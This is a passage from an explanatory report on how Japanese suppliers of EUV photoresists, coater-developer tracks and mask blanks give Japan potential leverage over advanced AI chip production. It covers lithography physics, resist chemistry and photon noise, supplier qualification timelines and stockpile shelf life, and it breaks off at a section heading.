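# Japanese suppliers of EUV photoresists, mask blanks and optical components, and control of advanced chip production

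## What EUV lithography needs and what counts as a dependency

Chipmakers use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography to print the finest patterns on their most advanced chips, using light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm (a nanometre is a billionth of a metre). The Dutch company ASML builds the printing machines, called scanners. The process also requires photoresist, or resist, the light-sensitive film on the silicon, and a mask blank, the coated glass plate onto which a mask maker writes the pattern. A few Japanese companies supply almost all of both. Japan's role in optics is narrower. The German firm Zeiss makes the scanner's main mirrors, while Japanese firms are important in mask inspection, in the membranes that protect masks, and in mask glass.

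The chips that train and run frontier AI systems depend on EUV, so a government that can withhold these materials might in principle control who makes such chips. Whether it could in practice depends on how EUV printing works and what it takes to switch suppliers.

### Printing one layer

A chip is a stack of dozens of patterned layers, which a chip factory (a fab) prints one after another on a silicon disc called a wafer. *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing* (Li, 2023) describes the sequence. The fab first deposits a thin film of conducting, insulating or semiconducting material and covers it with resist. The wafer then enters the scanner, which shines light onto a mask carrying that layer's pattern and projects a shrunken image of it onto the wafer. The light chemically changes the resist where it lands, making a positive resist soluble or hardening a negative one.

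Next the fab bakes the wafer and develops it, washing away the soluble parts of the resist. The remaining resist acts as a stencil. The fab etches the exposed film with gases or in a chemical bath, then strips off the leftover resist and starts on the next layer. According to Li, the whole process, from design to production, takes thousands of steps and can last more than three months.

Fabs use the two Japanese inputs, resist and mask blanks, at different rates. A fab uses up resist on every wafer, at every printed layer. It can reuse a mask, so it needs new blanks mainly when it starts a new chip design or replaces a worn mask.

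### Which chips need EUV

Chipmakers name their process generations "7 nm", "5 nm" and so on, but the numbers no longer measure anything in particular on the chip. Through its first 7 nm process, TSMC, the Taiwanese contract chipmaker, printed every layer with the older method, deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, which has a wavelength of 193 or 248 nm. Its first EUV process, a revised 7 nm process called N7+, entered volume production in the second quarter of 2019. TSMC (2019) reported that N7+ was 15% to 20% denser than the DUV version.

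So chipmakers can make 7 nm chips with or without EUV. Without it, they split a dense pattern over several masks and exposures, and TSMC's *Optimized for Mobile and AI* credits EUV with reducing the number of masking layers. Below 7 nm, EUV has become the normal method. ASML's *EUV lithography systems* says its standard EUV scanners are used for the foundation layers of 7, 5 and 3 nm chips. ASML sells its newer *TWINSCAN NXE:3800E* for 2 nm processors and leading-edge DRAM, the type of memory stacked beside the processor in AI accelerators.

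Frontier AI chips fall within this range. SemiAnalysis' *Another Giant Leap* reports that NVIDIA's B200 and B300 use 4NP, a process in TSMC's 5 nm family. Their successor, Rubin, is a 3 nm chip, according to HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet*. TrendForce, citing a Taiwanese newspaper, expects the 2027 version to use a 3 nm process too.

Die size explains much of this. Rubin has 336 billion transistors on two dies (a die is one piece of patterned silicon). NVIDIA describes both dies as reticle-limited, meaning they are as large as a scanner can expose in one go. To fit more transistors on a die that size, a designer has to make them smaller.

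### Mirrors, vacuum and the multilayer

Almost every material absorbs light of 13.5 nm, air included. A lens would swallow the light. It would also hardly bend it, since at this wavelength the refractive index of every material lies close to 1, the value for empty space. Van Schoot, Lok and colleagues, in *The High NA EUV exposure tool*, a set of slides by ASML and Zeiss engineers, derive the layout of the machine from these two facts: mirrors in place of lenses, a vacuum in place of air, and a very strong light source. (The vacuum is not perfect. Bits&Chips' *Tracing the path of light through an EUV scanner* notes that the machine needs some gas for thermal stability.)

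A plain polished surface reflects next to nothing when EUV light strikes it nearly head-on. The solution is a multilayer mirror, a stack of alternating molybdenum and silicon films. Each boundary between the two materials reflects a small part of the light, and the trick is to make all these weak reflections reinforce one another. They do so if the wave returning from one molybdenum-silicon pair has travelled exactly one wavelength further than the wave returning from the pair above it. The light crosses each pair twice, once going in and once coming out, so each pair should be half a wavelength thick. Bragg's law states this in general form:

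mλ = 2d sin α

Here d is the thickness of one pair, α the angle between the beam and the surface, λ the wavelength and m a whole number. For m = 1 and an almost perpendicular beam, sin α is close to 1 and d comes to 6.75 nm. *The refined EUV mask model* (2019) reports reflectivity measurements on a real stack and models it as 40 identical pairs of about 7 nm. These pairs are slightly thicker than 6.75 nm mainly because the wavelength is slightly longer inside the materials than in vacuum.

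*A Two-Mirror Faceted Projection System for EUV Lithography* (Es'kin, Ivanov and Martynova, 2026) reports that such a mirror with 40 to 50 pairs reflects about 70% of the light, and gives this reflectivity as the reason the industry settled on 13.5 nm. Van Schoot and colleagues explain that below 13 nm the light penetrates deeper into the stack, and the mirror then works only over a narrower band of wavelengths and angles.

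Even a good EUV mirror reflects only about 70% of the light that hits it, and the losses multiply with each mirror. Es'kin and colleagues cite a calculation for a scanner with four mirrors to light the mask and six to project the image. If each reflects 65%, about 1.3% of the light (0.65 to the tenth power) survives all ten. With so little light reaching the wafer, a resist that needs less of it lets the scanner print more wafers per hour. EUV resists also work differently from DUV ones. *Quantum Simulations for Extreme Ultraviolet Photolithography* (Kharazi, Fomichev and colleagues, 2026) explains that a cascade of electrons released by the photon drives much of the chemistry in EUV resists.

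Absorption also rules out the transparent masks used in DUV lithography. An EUV mask has to be a mirror with an absorbing pattern on top, and the blank that Hoya or AGC delivers already carries the reflective multilayer. The German mirrors and the Japanese blanks therefore reflect light in the same way, but they are separate products made by different companies.

### Numerical aperture and the half field

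How fine a scanner can print follows from a short formula, which ASML's *Rayleigh criterion equation* sets out:

CD = k₁ · λ / NA

CD, the critical dimension, is the size of the smallest printable feature. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how much light the optics can collect. In a vacuum, it equals the sine of half the angle of the cone of light converging on the wafer. The factor k₁ accounts for everything else in the process and cannot fall below 0.25.

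The best DUV scanners pass their 193 nm light through water and reach an NA of 1.35, which gives them a resolution limit of about 36 nm. Standard EUV scanners have an NA of only 0.33, but their limit is about 10 nm because the wavelength is so much shorter. ASML rates them at 13 nm in practice, which corresponds to a k₁ of 0.32. High-NA EUV scanners, the newest machines, have an NA of 0.55 and a rated resolution of 8 nm.

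The wider cone of light causes problems at the mask. Because the mask is reflective, light has to hit it at an angle so that the outgoing cone clears the incoming one, and a wider cone needs a larger angle. According to slides by van Schoot and colleagues, the multilayer's reflectivity falls off beyond about 11 degrees, whereas High-NA optics with the usual fourfold reduction would produce angles of about 18 degrees. The absorber pattern also casts shadows when light hits it at a large angle.

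Greater reduction narrows the cone of light at the mask. *High-numerical aperture extreme ultraviolet scanner for 8-nm lithography and beyond* (2017) found in simulations that an eightfold reduction would solve the problem. With today's masks, however, it would cut the printed area to a quarter of the usual size and throughput to fewer than 100 wafers an hour. The designers therefore chose optics that shrink the pattern eight times in the direction where the angles are worst and four times in the other. The usable part of a mask measures 104 × 132 mm, so a fourfold reduction in both directions gives the standard field of 26 × 33 mm. Reducing the long side eightfold instead halves the field to 26 × 16.5 mm.

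The half field of High-NA scanners is especially awkward for AI chips. HWCooling puts each Rubin die at around 800 mm², while a half field covers 429 mm². To print such a die on a High-NA scanner, a chipmaker would have to expose two halves and join them precisely, a process called stitching. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC, Samsung, and Intel shore up support with ASML* reports that stitching lowers the current model's output from 175 wafers an hour to around 125.

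The alternative is a mask twice as long. ASML and TSMC announced in September 2026 that they aim to have a pilot line by 2031 and to be ready for advanced production by 2033 (ASML, 2026). According to Tom's Hardware, blank makers would need new or modified equipment to coat the larger plates evenly, and would have to keep making the current size too. High-NA will therefore use the same size of blank as standard EUV for the next several years. TSMC plans to use High-NA in volume only from 2030, so the supply of AI chips currently depends on standard EUV and its materials.

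### Qualification and second sources

Qualification means the tests a chipmaker runs before it allows a material into volume production. Good results in a supplier's laboratory are not enough, because the chipmaker has to try the material with its own scanners, masks, baking temperatures and etching recipes. It compares line widths, defects and finally yield (the share of chips that work) with the results from its current material. It tuned its process to that material, so it may have to retune it for a replacement, and it learns the yield only after wafers have gone through the remaining steps. ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026) describes the qualification of a machine. Intel qualified High-NA scanners for certain layers of its 18A process, which standard EUV scanners were already printing, and product from the new machines shipped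 at matched yields. Intel and ASML finished assembling the first commercial High-NA scanner at Intel's Oregon site in 2024, and ASML announced volume production in July 2026. Those two years include much besides testing, and a resist or a blank has its own timetable, but the interval gives some idea of how long it can take before a fab relies on a product that already works.

A second source is another supplier that the chipmaker has already qualified and that can deliver the volume needed. Li names Fujifilm, Dow and JSR as makers of resist for chips in general, but a fab can switch among them only if it has qualified more than one for the EUV layer in question and the alternative supplier has the plant to serve a much larger customer at short notice. Intel's layers have two qualified production routes but no second source of scanners, because ASML makes both.

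### One firm or one country

Depending on a single firm is a different risk from depending on a single country. ASML's *Our products* calls the company's EUV technology "unique to ASML", and ASML's *Lenses & mirrors* states that Zeiss has supplied the optics for all its lithography systems since the late 1980s. These are single-firm dependences because no other company can replace ASML or Zeiss if either stops.

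Mask blanks are closer to a single-country dependence. AGC could take over part of Hoya's orders if a fire closed a Hoya plant, limited by AGC's capacity and by which of its blanks customers have qualified. But neither company could ship from Japan if the Japanese government refused export licences.

A single firm can also be subject to several governments. The slides by van Schoot and colleagues show the main modules of the High-NA scanner being assembled in Veldhoven in the Netherlands, Oberkochen in Germany, and Wilton and San Diego in the United States. Chipmakers can buy the machine from only one company, but any of the three governments could hold it up.

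### Four questions for each input

Every case of supposed leverage over chip production comes down to four questions:

1. How many firms supply the input, at the quality and volume a leading fab needs?
2. How many governments have jurisdiction over that supply?
3. How long would a replacement take, counting development, new plant and qualification?
4. How long would existing stocks last?

The answers to the last two have to be set against each other. If a fab holds six months of a material and a replacement takes two years, a cutoff costs it eighteen months of production. If the stock outlasts the search for a replacement, the fab pays more but never stops. (The figures are only for illustration.)

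Public debate tends to rely on market share, which is each company's part of past sales. Market share helps with the first question, though it leaves out whether smaller suppliers could expand, and it doesn't help with the others. Shares usually count sales by the company's nationality, while a government's export controls may depend on where the plant is or whose technology it uses. Shares also don't show how long a monopoly would last after a cutoff. A company that supplies 90% of a material might keep its monopoly for only a few months if a rival has a qualified product and idle capacity, but for many years if the rival's product is still in the laboratory.

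Sales figures also don't show stocks, which work differently for each input. A scanner already in the fab keeps printing after deliveries stop, at least until it needs parts. Bits&Chips puts the life of the mirror that collects light at the source at well over a year. A fab that has its masks can keep making the same chip without new blanks, so an embargo on blanks would first hurt new designs. A fab can run for the least time without deliveries of resist, because it uses resist continuously and resist deteriorates in storage.

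## EUV photoresists and their Japanese suppliers

Chipmakers print most of their EUV layers in chemically amplified resists, a type they already knew from DUV lithography. Light releases a little acid in the film, and each acid molecule triggers many reactions in the surrounding polymer that make it soluble. Metal oxide resists, which absorb more of the light, are the main alternative. Holzmeier, van Setten and colleagues (2026) point out in *More is not always better* that a better amplified resist would still appeal to the industry because fabs could adopt it with fewer changes to their existing equipment.

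### From photon to pattern

Resist reaches the fab as a liquid. A machine called a track drops it onto the wafer and spins the wafer at high speed, which leaves a film about 35 nm thick. A first bake then drives off the remaining solvent. *Unraveling the Reaction Mechanisms in a Chemically Amplified EUV Photoresist* (Galleni, Singh and colleagues, 2025) gives the recipe for a model resist that Fujifilm supplied to imec, a Belgian research institute. By weight, it is 76% polymer, whose side groups stop it dissolving in the developer; 17% photoacid generator, a compound that can release a strong acid; and 7% quencher, a base that neutralises acid.

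A photon of 13.5 nm light carries 92 electronvolts (eV) of energy, far more than it takes to knock an electron out of a molecule, and almost any molecule in the film can absorb it. The electron leaves with 55 to 85 eV. It travels only a nanometre or two between collisions, which free more electrons with less energy. When one of these slower electrons reaches a molecule of photoacid generator, it can break the molecule up and so release acid. (A 193 nm photon carries only 6.4 eV. In DUV lithography, the photoacid generator absorbs the photon itself, without the cascade of electrons.)

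The fab then bakes the wafer a second time. Heat lets the acid move through the film and cut side groups off the polymer. The reaction doesn't use up the acid, so one acid molecule can remove many side groups before a quencher neutralizes it. A polymer chain that has lost enough side groups dissolves in the water-based developer, which washes away the exposed parts of a positive resist.

Hinsberg and Houle (2024), in *A Comparison of the Spatial Statistics of Random and Defined-Sequence Photoresist Films*, simulated these steps in a small cube of film. They assumed that each absorbed photon releases four acid molecules within 4 nm of where it is absorbed, and that the film is made of units about 1 nm across, 30% of which carry a removable side group. Under these assumptions, an acid molecule that can move 2 nm has about 10 such groups within reach, and one that can move 5 nm has about 157.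 Letting the acid travel further makes the resist more sensitive, but it also spreads the reaction into areas that were meant to stay unexposed.

Chemists still don't fully understand how EUV light produces acid in a photoresist. Galleni and colleagues exposed Fujifilm's model resist to EUV light and measured the electrons it gave off. At a high dose, the signals linked to fluorine weakened, and the researchers used simulations to trace the change to the photoacid generator. The light apparently destroyed some of the generator before it could form acid. The effect was clear only at 200 millijoules per square centimetre (mJ/cm²), several times a normal working dose, so it may be small in production.

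Holzmeier and colleagues studied a fluorine-rich photoacid generator, which absorbs EUV light well and so should produce more acid. They hit single molecules with 92 eV light and measured the masses of the fragments. Only 3.1% of the ion signal came from intact molecules, and none of the main ways the rest broke apart could lead to the acid the resist needs. Molecules in a gas may behave differently from molecules in a film, but earlier work with slow electrons had given an equally poor result. Absorption alone therefore doesn't reliably predict how well a new ingredient will work, so a supplier has to make the resist and expose it to find out.

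### Resolution, roughness and sensitivity

Engineers judge a resist mainly by three properties. Resolution is the smallest feature it can print. Line-edge roughness is how far the edge of a printed line strays from straight. Sensitivity is the dose of light the resist needs, and lower is better. Improving one usually makes another worse. A more reactive resist needs fewer photons, but the random differences from place to place grow and the edges get rougher. Adding quencher sharpens the edges by keeping the acid closer to where it started, but it also uses up acid, which raises the dose needed.

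A common way to compare resists is the Z-factor:

Z = R³ · L² · S

In the formula Z = R³ · L² · S, R is half the distance from one line to the next, L is the line-edge roughness and S is the dose. A lower Z is better. The formula follows from a rough argument about counting photons. The number absorbed in a cube of resist with side R is proportional to R³ · S. Random variation in a count of N photons is about √N, or 1/√N of the total. If roughness is proportional to that relative variation, L² is proportional to 1/(R³ · S), so Z stays about the same for a given type of resist. If a chipmaker shrinks its lines to 70% of their former width and wants the same roughness, the dose has to rise almost threefold unless the resist improves, because 0.7³ is about 0.34.

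Suppliers have made slow progress in reducing roughness. *Recent efforts of vapour-phase strategies for EUV resist* (Chu, Le and colleagues, 2026) reports that early chemically amplified EUV resists had a roughness of about 2.5 nm, and that even improved versions remain above 1.7 nm. The industry's roadmap target is 0.7 nm by 2035.

One idea is to attach the photoacid generator to the polymer so that the generator can't clump. Murashige (2023), in *Trends in High-End Photoresists*, a study for Mizuho Bank, expected chipmakers to adopt such resists at 2 nm because they resemble those already in use. He also warned that the polymers would still be spread unevenly through the film. Hinsberg and Houle simulated polymers whose units all come in the same fixed order. Once the chains had packed into a film, the ingredients were spread almost as randomly as before, although the printed image differed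 in some cases.

### Counting photons

Some of the roughness occurs because photons arrive at random and EUV lithography uses few of them. The average number that land on an area is the dose times the area, divided by the energy of one photon.

A dose of 30 mJ/cm² delivers 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules to each square nanometre. An EUV photon carries 92 eV, or 1.47 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules, so about 20 photons land on each square nanometre and about 8,000 on a 20 × 20 nm hole. The same dose of 193 nm light would deliver roughly 115,000 photons to the hole, because each photon carries about a fourteenth of the energy.

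Most EUV photons pass straight through the resist. The fraction that a film absorbs is 1 − e^(−αd), where d is its thickness and α its absorption coefficient. Hasan, Deeb and colleagues (2024), in *Recent Advances in Metal-Oxide-Based Photoresists for EUV Lithography*, give 4.8 per micrometre as typical of an organic resist, so a 35 nm film absorbs about 15% of the light. That leaves about 1,250 photons to print the hole. (Published coefficients for organic resists run from 3 to 6 per micrometre, according to *Data‐driven elemental descriptors for rational design of high‐sensitivity extreme ultraviolet photoresists*, which would put the number between about 800 and 1,550.)

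If a contact hole absorbs 1,250 photons on average, the standard deviation is the square root of that number, about 35, or 2.8%. A fab makes billions of these holes, so even very rare large deviations matter. *Can we improve the energy efficiency of EUV lithography?* (2024) puts the highest tolerable failure rate for contact holes in large logic chips at 3 in 100 billion. About that share of holes will absorb at least 18% fewer photons than average by chance alone, so the resist has to open a hole properly even with 18% fewer photons. The variation is larger at the edge of a feature, where a 5 × 5 nm patch absorbs only about 80 photons and the standard deviation is 11%, which is one cause of rough lines.

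When the variation is too large, a hole may fail to open or may merge with its neighbour, and a line may break. A single such failure can ruin a chip. One layer of an 800 mm² die, about the size of one of Rubin's, has room for 500 billion holes spaced 40 nm apart. If the design uses only 2% of those positions, the layer has 10 billion holes. At a failure rate of 3 × 10⁻¹¹ per hole, the average die has 0.3 failures in that layer, and 74% of dies have none. At a rate of one in a million, every die has about 10,000 failures.

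Chen reports in *Explaining ppm-level Stochastic Defectivity in a 3nm Via EUV Lithography Process* that experiments up to mid-2025 found failure rates of around one in a million for a 3 nm via layer, many orders of magnitude above what simple estimates from photon and electron noise predict. Chipmakers sell 3 nm chips in volume, so this rate can't apply to every via in production. They may use more light or follow different design rules, and designers can duplicate important connections or switch off faulty cores. Still, the gap between the measured and predicted rates suggests that photon noise is only part of the problem and that the resist chemistry also contributes a good deal.

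Levinson and Brunner argue that the dose has to be high enough to keep photon noise from causing heavy losses, whatever the type of resist. But doubling the dose also doubles the time the scanner spends exposing each wafer. A resist that gives the same yield at a lower dose therefore saves scanner time, which costs far more than the resist. Digital Today, a Korean news outlet, gives an average price of about $1,800 a gallon for EUV resist. At an illustrative 2 ml per wafer, the resist for one layer costs about a dollar, so a fab gains little from a cheaper product that puts yield at risk.

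### The suppliers and their inputs

Kodak developed photoresist in the United States in the 1950s, and Tokyo Ohka Kogyo (TOK) began its own work in 1962. Murashige lists JSR, Sumitomo Chemical, Fujifilm and Shin-Etsu Chemical as the Japanese companies that followed, and says they survived as latecomers because their technology was better. He also thinks competition among them pushed them to keep improving.

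TOK is now the largest supplier of photoresist of all kinds, according to Tom's Hardware's *Japanese chemical giant JSR expands to Taiwan for EUV photoresist production*. It has been in Taiwan for more than a decade and announced a ¥20 billion plant in South Korea in late 2025 to serve Samsung. JSR, which a Japanese state-backed fund bought in 2024, has about a quarter of the world market. It has been sending customers samples from Japan, the United States and Belgium, and is adding plants in Taiwan and South Korea. Shin-Etsu, which ranks third, runs a production line in Douliu, Taiwan, and is building an ¥83 billion factory in Isesaki, north-west of Tokyo.

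Fujifilm and Sumitomo Chemical are also established resist makers, but they have a much smaller share of the EUV business. Fujifilm's work with imec shows that it can formulate a chemically amplified EUV resist, but a model resist for research is very different from a product that a fab buys in large quantities. The same caution applies to any company that has the chemistry but few EUV customers.

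These companies depend on makers of polymers, photoacid generators and the smaller molecules from which both are built. According to Murashige, a chemical maker needs a separate reactor for each polymer or building block to avoid contamination, and customers now want more varieties in smaller quantities and at higher purity. The chemical makers carry much of the investment and risk. He regards the trust between them and the resist companies as one of Japan's main advantages. A newcomer elsewhere would need such a network as well as a resist recipe.

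Where these inputs are made also affects how far a resist plant abroad would protect a chipmaker from a Japanese export ban. If a plant in Taiwan mixes resist from polymers made in Japan, a ban that covered the polymers would stop production once the plant's polymer stock ran out. The plant could carry on if it made its own polymers or bought them outside Japan.

Japan in turn relies on China for fluorite, the mineral from which industry gets the fluorine in many photoacid generators, including the one in Fujifilm's model resist. Murashige attributes this reliance to cost and quality, and notes that Mexico and South Africa also have relatively large reserves. Resist makers need little fluorite and could probably afford to pay more for it, so China seems to have less leverage through fluorite than Japan has through resist. New fluorine compounds would still have to pass purity tests.

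### How large is the Japanese share?

Published estimates of the Japanese share of the EUV resist market range from about 85% to more than 95%, but they don't all measure the same thing.

| Estimate | What it counts | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nearly 85% | Production volume of JSR, TOK and Shin-Etsu | Unnamed "industry estimates", in Tom's Hardware |
| About 90% | The same three companies' share of the market in 2025 | QYResearch, a market research firm, in Digital Today |
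| More than 95% | Apparently the same three companies' share | VisionTimes, a news outlet, in Digital Today |

The first figure is measured in litres and the second may be measured in money, so both could be right if the three leaders charge more than their rivals. The third deserves the least weight because it comes from one news report quoting another and could refer to all Japanese suppliers. Company filings would be a better basis because their sales figures are audited, but neither outlet traces its figure to them. Filings have also become harder to use because JSR left the Tokyo Stock Exchange in June 2024. The evidence supports little more than a rough estimate of 85% to 90% for the three companies.

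The differences matter less for who has jurisdiction, since all three companies are Japanese, than for how quickly other suppliers could replace them. If the three leaders stopped deliveries, the remaining suppliers would have to produce almost seven times as much to fill the gap if the leaders had 85% of the market, and twenty times as much if they had 95%. The remaining suppliers include Fujifilm and Sumitomo Chemical, which a Japanese export ban would also cover, so the non-Japanese share is smaller than 10% to 15%. Korean and American companies are trying to increase that share, while Chinese suppliers have yet to establish themselves in EUV resist.

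Global market share also does not show how much a single fab depends on each supplier. A fab may depend entirely on JSR for one layer and on TOK for the next.

### Coating and developing tools

A fab also needs a track, a machine next to the scanner that coats wafers with resist before exposure and bakes and develops them afterwards. Fabs depend on even fewer Japanese suppliers for EUV tracks than for resist. Patel (2021), in *Lam Research, Tokyo Electron, JSR Battle It Out*, put Tokyo Electron's share of EUV tracks at 100% and reported that one of its models stood beside every ASML EUV scanner. Toshiki Kawai, the company's chief executive, also claimed a 100% share for EUV mass production in an interview with The Worldfolio, and about 90% for tracks of all kinds. Envalith, an investment research service, puts the share for all kinds at 91% in 2025.

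Kawai's figure is a company's claim about itself, but it agrees with Patel's. His reference to mass production matters because a second company has a machine that can do the job, at least in tests. SCREEN Semiconductor Solutions' *Enhancing Sustainability in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2025) shows the firm's DT-3000 track coating and developing wafers for an ASML EUV scanner in a standard evaluation. If chipmakers qualified SCREEN's tracks for production, they would depend less on a single firm, but they would still depend as much on Japan, because SCREEN is also Japanese.

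Dry resist would be a route outside Japan. The American toolmaker Lam Research deposits it from a vapour and develops it without liquid. It replaces both the liquid resist and the coater-developer track, so a fab would have to requalify both the material and the equipment.

Halting deliveries of tracks would also take effect more slowly than halting deliveries of resist. Tracks already in the fab, like scanners, would keep running for a while, so a ban would mainly prevent new production lines from opening.

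### How a chipmaker qualifies a resist

A new resist starts as a small sample. The supplier measures how much light it needs, how small a pattern it prints and how rough the edges are. Much of this early work can use an electron beam instead of EUV light. Chu and colleagues report that the two methods rank organic resists in much the same order, because slow electrons drive most of the chemistry in both. The match isn't perfect because the first step of the exposure differs, so the supplier eventually needs an EUV scanner.

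Resist companies can't easily buy their own EUV scanners. Murashige put the price at tens of billions of yen each, and the whole resist market at ¥230 billion. In 2023, Japanese suppliers had to send their most advanced resists by air to Taiwan, South Korea, the United States or Europe for testing. Tom's Hardware reports that JSR spent weeks on shipping alone in every round, and that each new generation of chips takes hundreds of test cycles between the supplier and the chipmaker. Two hundred consecutive rounds of three weeks would take more than eleven years, so the companies must test many versions at once. The shipping delays probably help explain why TSMC asked JSR for a plant in Taiwan.

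A resist that prints well also has to work with the rest of the process. It lies on top of other thin films, and its pattern has to survive the etching that transfers it into them. A thin resist may wear away before the etching is finished, while a thick one may collapse as the developer drains from between the lines, because surface tension pulls them together. According to Patel, collapse became a serious problem when lines were less than 28 nm apart from centre to centre, the spacing in TSMC's N4 process, and Tokyo Electron developed a new rinse to extend the limit to about 24 nm. A chipmaker that changes its resist may therefore have to change its rinse too. If the new resist prints features at slightly different sizes, the chipmaker may also need new masks, which require new blanks.

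The next test is for defects. By a standard statistical rule, a chipmaker that checks n holes and finds no failures can be 95% sure that the failure rate is below 3/n. To be 95% sure that fewer than 3 in 100 billion holes fail, it would have to check 100 billion holes without finding a failure. No laboratory sample provides that many, and inspecting each hole with an electron microscope would take far too long. The chipmaker therefore has to rely partly on cruder tests and partly on making real chips to see how many work.

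Counts of other defects can also look better than they are. Patel mentions Tokyo Electron's claim of 0.1 defects per square centimetre for a metal oxide process. On an 800 mm² die, that comes to 0.8 defects per layer, or 16 over twenty layers. Many of them would be harmless, but the chipmaker has to find out how many are harmful.

The supplier must also show that its resist is the same from batch to batch, because an impurity too faint for most chemical tests can affect a film only a few dozen molecules thick. In 2019, a resist problem at TSMC's Fab 14B cost the company $550 million, according to Patel. That resist was for an older process, and TSMC was buying from experienced suppliers. Fab managers therefore have good reason to distrust a new supplier's first batches.

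Finally, the chipmaker runs pilot lots, small groups of wafers that go through the whole process. This stage is hard to speed up. If a wafer spends about three months in the fab, a hypothetical three rounds of pilot lots in succession would take nine months, even if nothing went wrong and the engineers needed no time to study the results. After approval, the supplier normally has to tell the chipmaker before it changes an ingredient, a piece of equipment or a factory, and the chipmaker may repeat some of the tests. So TOK can't immediately switch production of a resist qualified from a plant in Japan to a plant in Taiwan, although moving it should take much less time than qualifying a rival's resist.

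Published estimates of how long the whole process takes are vague. Tom's Hardware calls it "multi-year" and doesn't give a duration for any particular resist. Building a plant adds time if the supplier lacks capacity. JSR set up its joint venture in Taiwan in April 2026 and expects the plant to open in 2028 at the earliest. A supplier can develop a resist on a small line while it builds a larger one, but output from the new plant still needs approval. A company without an approved EUV resist would probably need more than two years.

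Much of this work begins again with each new generation of chips. Smaller holes collect fewer photons at the same dose, so a resist that was good enough before may now leave too many holes closed. The surrounding films and etching recipes change too. High-NA scanners add another difficulty because they keep the image sharp over a much shorter depth. Chu and colleagues estimate that this depth shrinks by a factor of about 2.8, and they expect resist films to become thinner than 10 nm. At the absorption coefficient used above, such a film would absorb less than 5% of the light, compared with 15% for a 35 nm film.

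The restart gives rivals an opening, since even the incumbent has to prove its resist again. But the incumbent already has years of data from the customer's fab, and its engineers usually work on the next process long before the chipmaker announces it. A rival that waits until production begins has to persuade the chipmaker to change a process that already works.

### Shelf life and stockpiles

Resist is cheap enough to stockpile in large amounts, but it degrades in storage, so a stockpile may not last if a replacement takes years. Resist is designed to react, and it does so slowly even in the bottle. Some of the photoacid generator may break down, the polymer can lose side groups, and small particles can form in the liquid. Cold storage slows these changes but doesn't stop them. Changes too small to matter in a coarser process may change the required dose or raise the defect count enough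 to spoil an EUV layer.

Resist makers therefore put an expiry date on each batch, usually some months to about a year after production. They rarely publish shelf lives for EUV grades, so the figure for a particular fab is uncertain.

The expiry date limits how long a fab can keep running without deliveries, however much resist it buys. Suppose a resist lasts nine months and is one month old when the fab finishes testing it. The fab can usefully hold eight months' supply, provided it uses the oldest bottles first. If deliveries stop, even the newest bottles will expire within eight months. Rationing would not extend that limit. If a chipmaker stopped making phone chips to save resist for AI processors, the saved resist would still expire on the same date.

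A fab could extend the limit somewhat by retesting old batches and using those that still perform well, perhaps on less demanding layers. A supplier could also store dry ingredients, which may last longer than the finished liquid, outside Japan and mix them when a customer needs resist. That would require a plant abroad that the chipmaker had approved before a cutoff.

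## EUV mask blanks from Hoya and AGC

Mask blanks consist of glass and metal, so they last much longer in storage than resist, and even a large chipmaker needs only a few thousand a year. But a blank must be almost free of defects across its whole surface, and only Hoya and AGC have made such blanks in volume. In November 2026 the Korean press reported that Hoya could not make enough for Samsung.

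### How a blank is made

A blank starts as a plate of glass six inches square. An EUV mask absorbs the light it doesn't reflect and warms up, so the quartz glass used in DUV masks would expand too much. Warming a quartz plate by one degree would lengthen its 132 mm pattern by about 66 nm. After the scanner's fourfold reduction, the image would be 16 nm too long, which is more than the width of the finest lines. The scanner can correct even stretching but corrects uneven stretching poorly. Blank makers therefore use a glass of silicon dioxide and titanium dioxide that expands about a hundredth as much.

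The maker then polishes and cleans the plate. It has to be extremely flat because the light in a standard EUV scanner strikes the mask at about 6 degrees from the perpendicular. A spot that is 50 nm too high shifts its part of the pattern sideways by about 5 nm on the mask and 1.3 nm on the wafer.

Next comes the reflective multilayer. Semiconductor Engineering, a trade publication, described the process around 2018: a machine deposits 40 to 50 pairs of silicon and molybdenum films, which together are 250 to 350 nm thick. One film in each pair is about 4.1 nm thick and the other about 2.8 nm, according to *EUV mask technologies* (2024), a history of the mask industry based partly on a survey of its main suppliers. (The paper gives the larger figure for molybdenum, but silicon is normally the thicker film.)

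Hoya uses ion beam deposition for this step, as Geoff Akiki, the head of its blanks business, explained in Semiconductor Engineering's *Why Mask Blanks Are Critical*. A beam of ions knocks atoms off a block of silicon or molybdenum, and the atoms settle on the glass. The machine has to switch between the two materials 80 to 100 times without dropping a particle on the plate.

A thin ruthenium cap on top of the stack protects it. The absorber, a tantalum-based film, sits above the cap, and the mask maker later etches it away wherever the mask should reflect light. A chromium nitride coating on the back of the plate lets the scanner hold the mask with an electric field.

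Finally, the maker inspects the blank. Akiki said that Hoya uses ordinary light for screening, but that the standard that matters is actinic inspection, which uses the same 13.5 nm light as the scanner. Light of that wavelength penetrates the stack, so what lies beneath the surface affects it, as it will when the mask prints a wafer.

### Why a bump of one nanometre matters

Blanks have two kinds of defect. Amplitude defects are particles and pits on the surface that make a spot reflect less light. Phase defects are bumps and pits buried in or under the stack. The films over a phase defect may reflect as much light as those around it, but from the wrong height.

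Suppose a speck on the glass leaves a bump of height h, and every film above it follows the same shape. Light reflected from the bump travels a distance h less on the way in and h less on the way out, so it comes back ahead of the light from the flat mirror around it. The phase difference is

Δφ = 360° · 2h / λ

A 1 nm bump shifts the phase of 13.5 nm light by an angle Δφ of 53 degrees. At a height of 3.4 nm, a quarter of the wavelength, the shift reaches 180 degrees and the waves reflected from the bump and its flat surroundings cancel. If each contributed half the light at a point on the wafer, the brightness there would fall by sin²(Δφ/2), which is 20% for the 1 nm bump and 100% for the 3.4 nm one. The real loss also depends on the bump's width and how much the films smooth it out. On a DUV mask, a 1 nm bump would shift the phase by only about one degree, because the light passes through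 the glass just once and its wavelength is 14 times longer.

A contact hole has to open even when it receives 18% fewer photons than average, so the resist has little margin for losing another 20%. The mask defect is also worse than a random shortfall of photons in that it recurs at the same place in every exposure. If a mask carries ten small dies, one defect ruins a tenth of the chips. A die like Rubin's fills nearly the whole field, so the same defect could ruin every chip the mask prints.

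### Hiding defects, and what it does to yield and price

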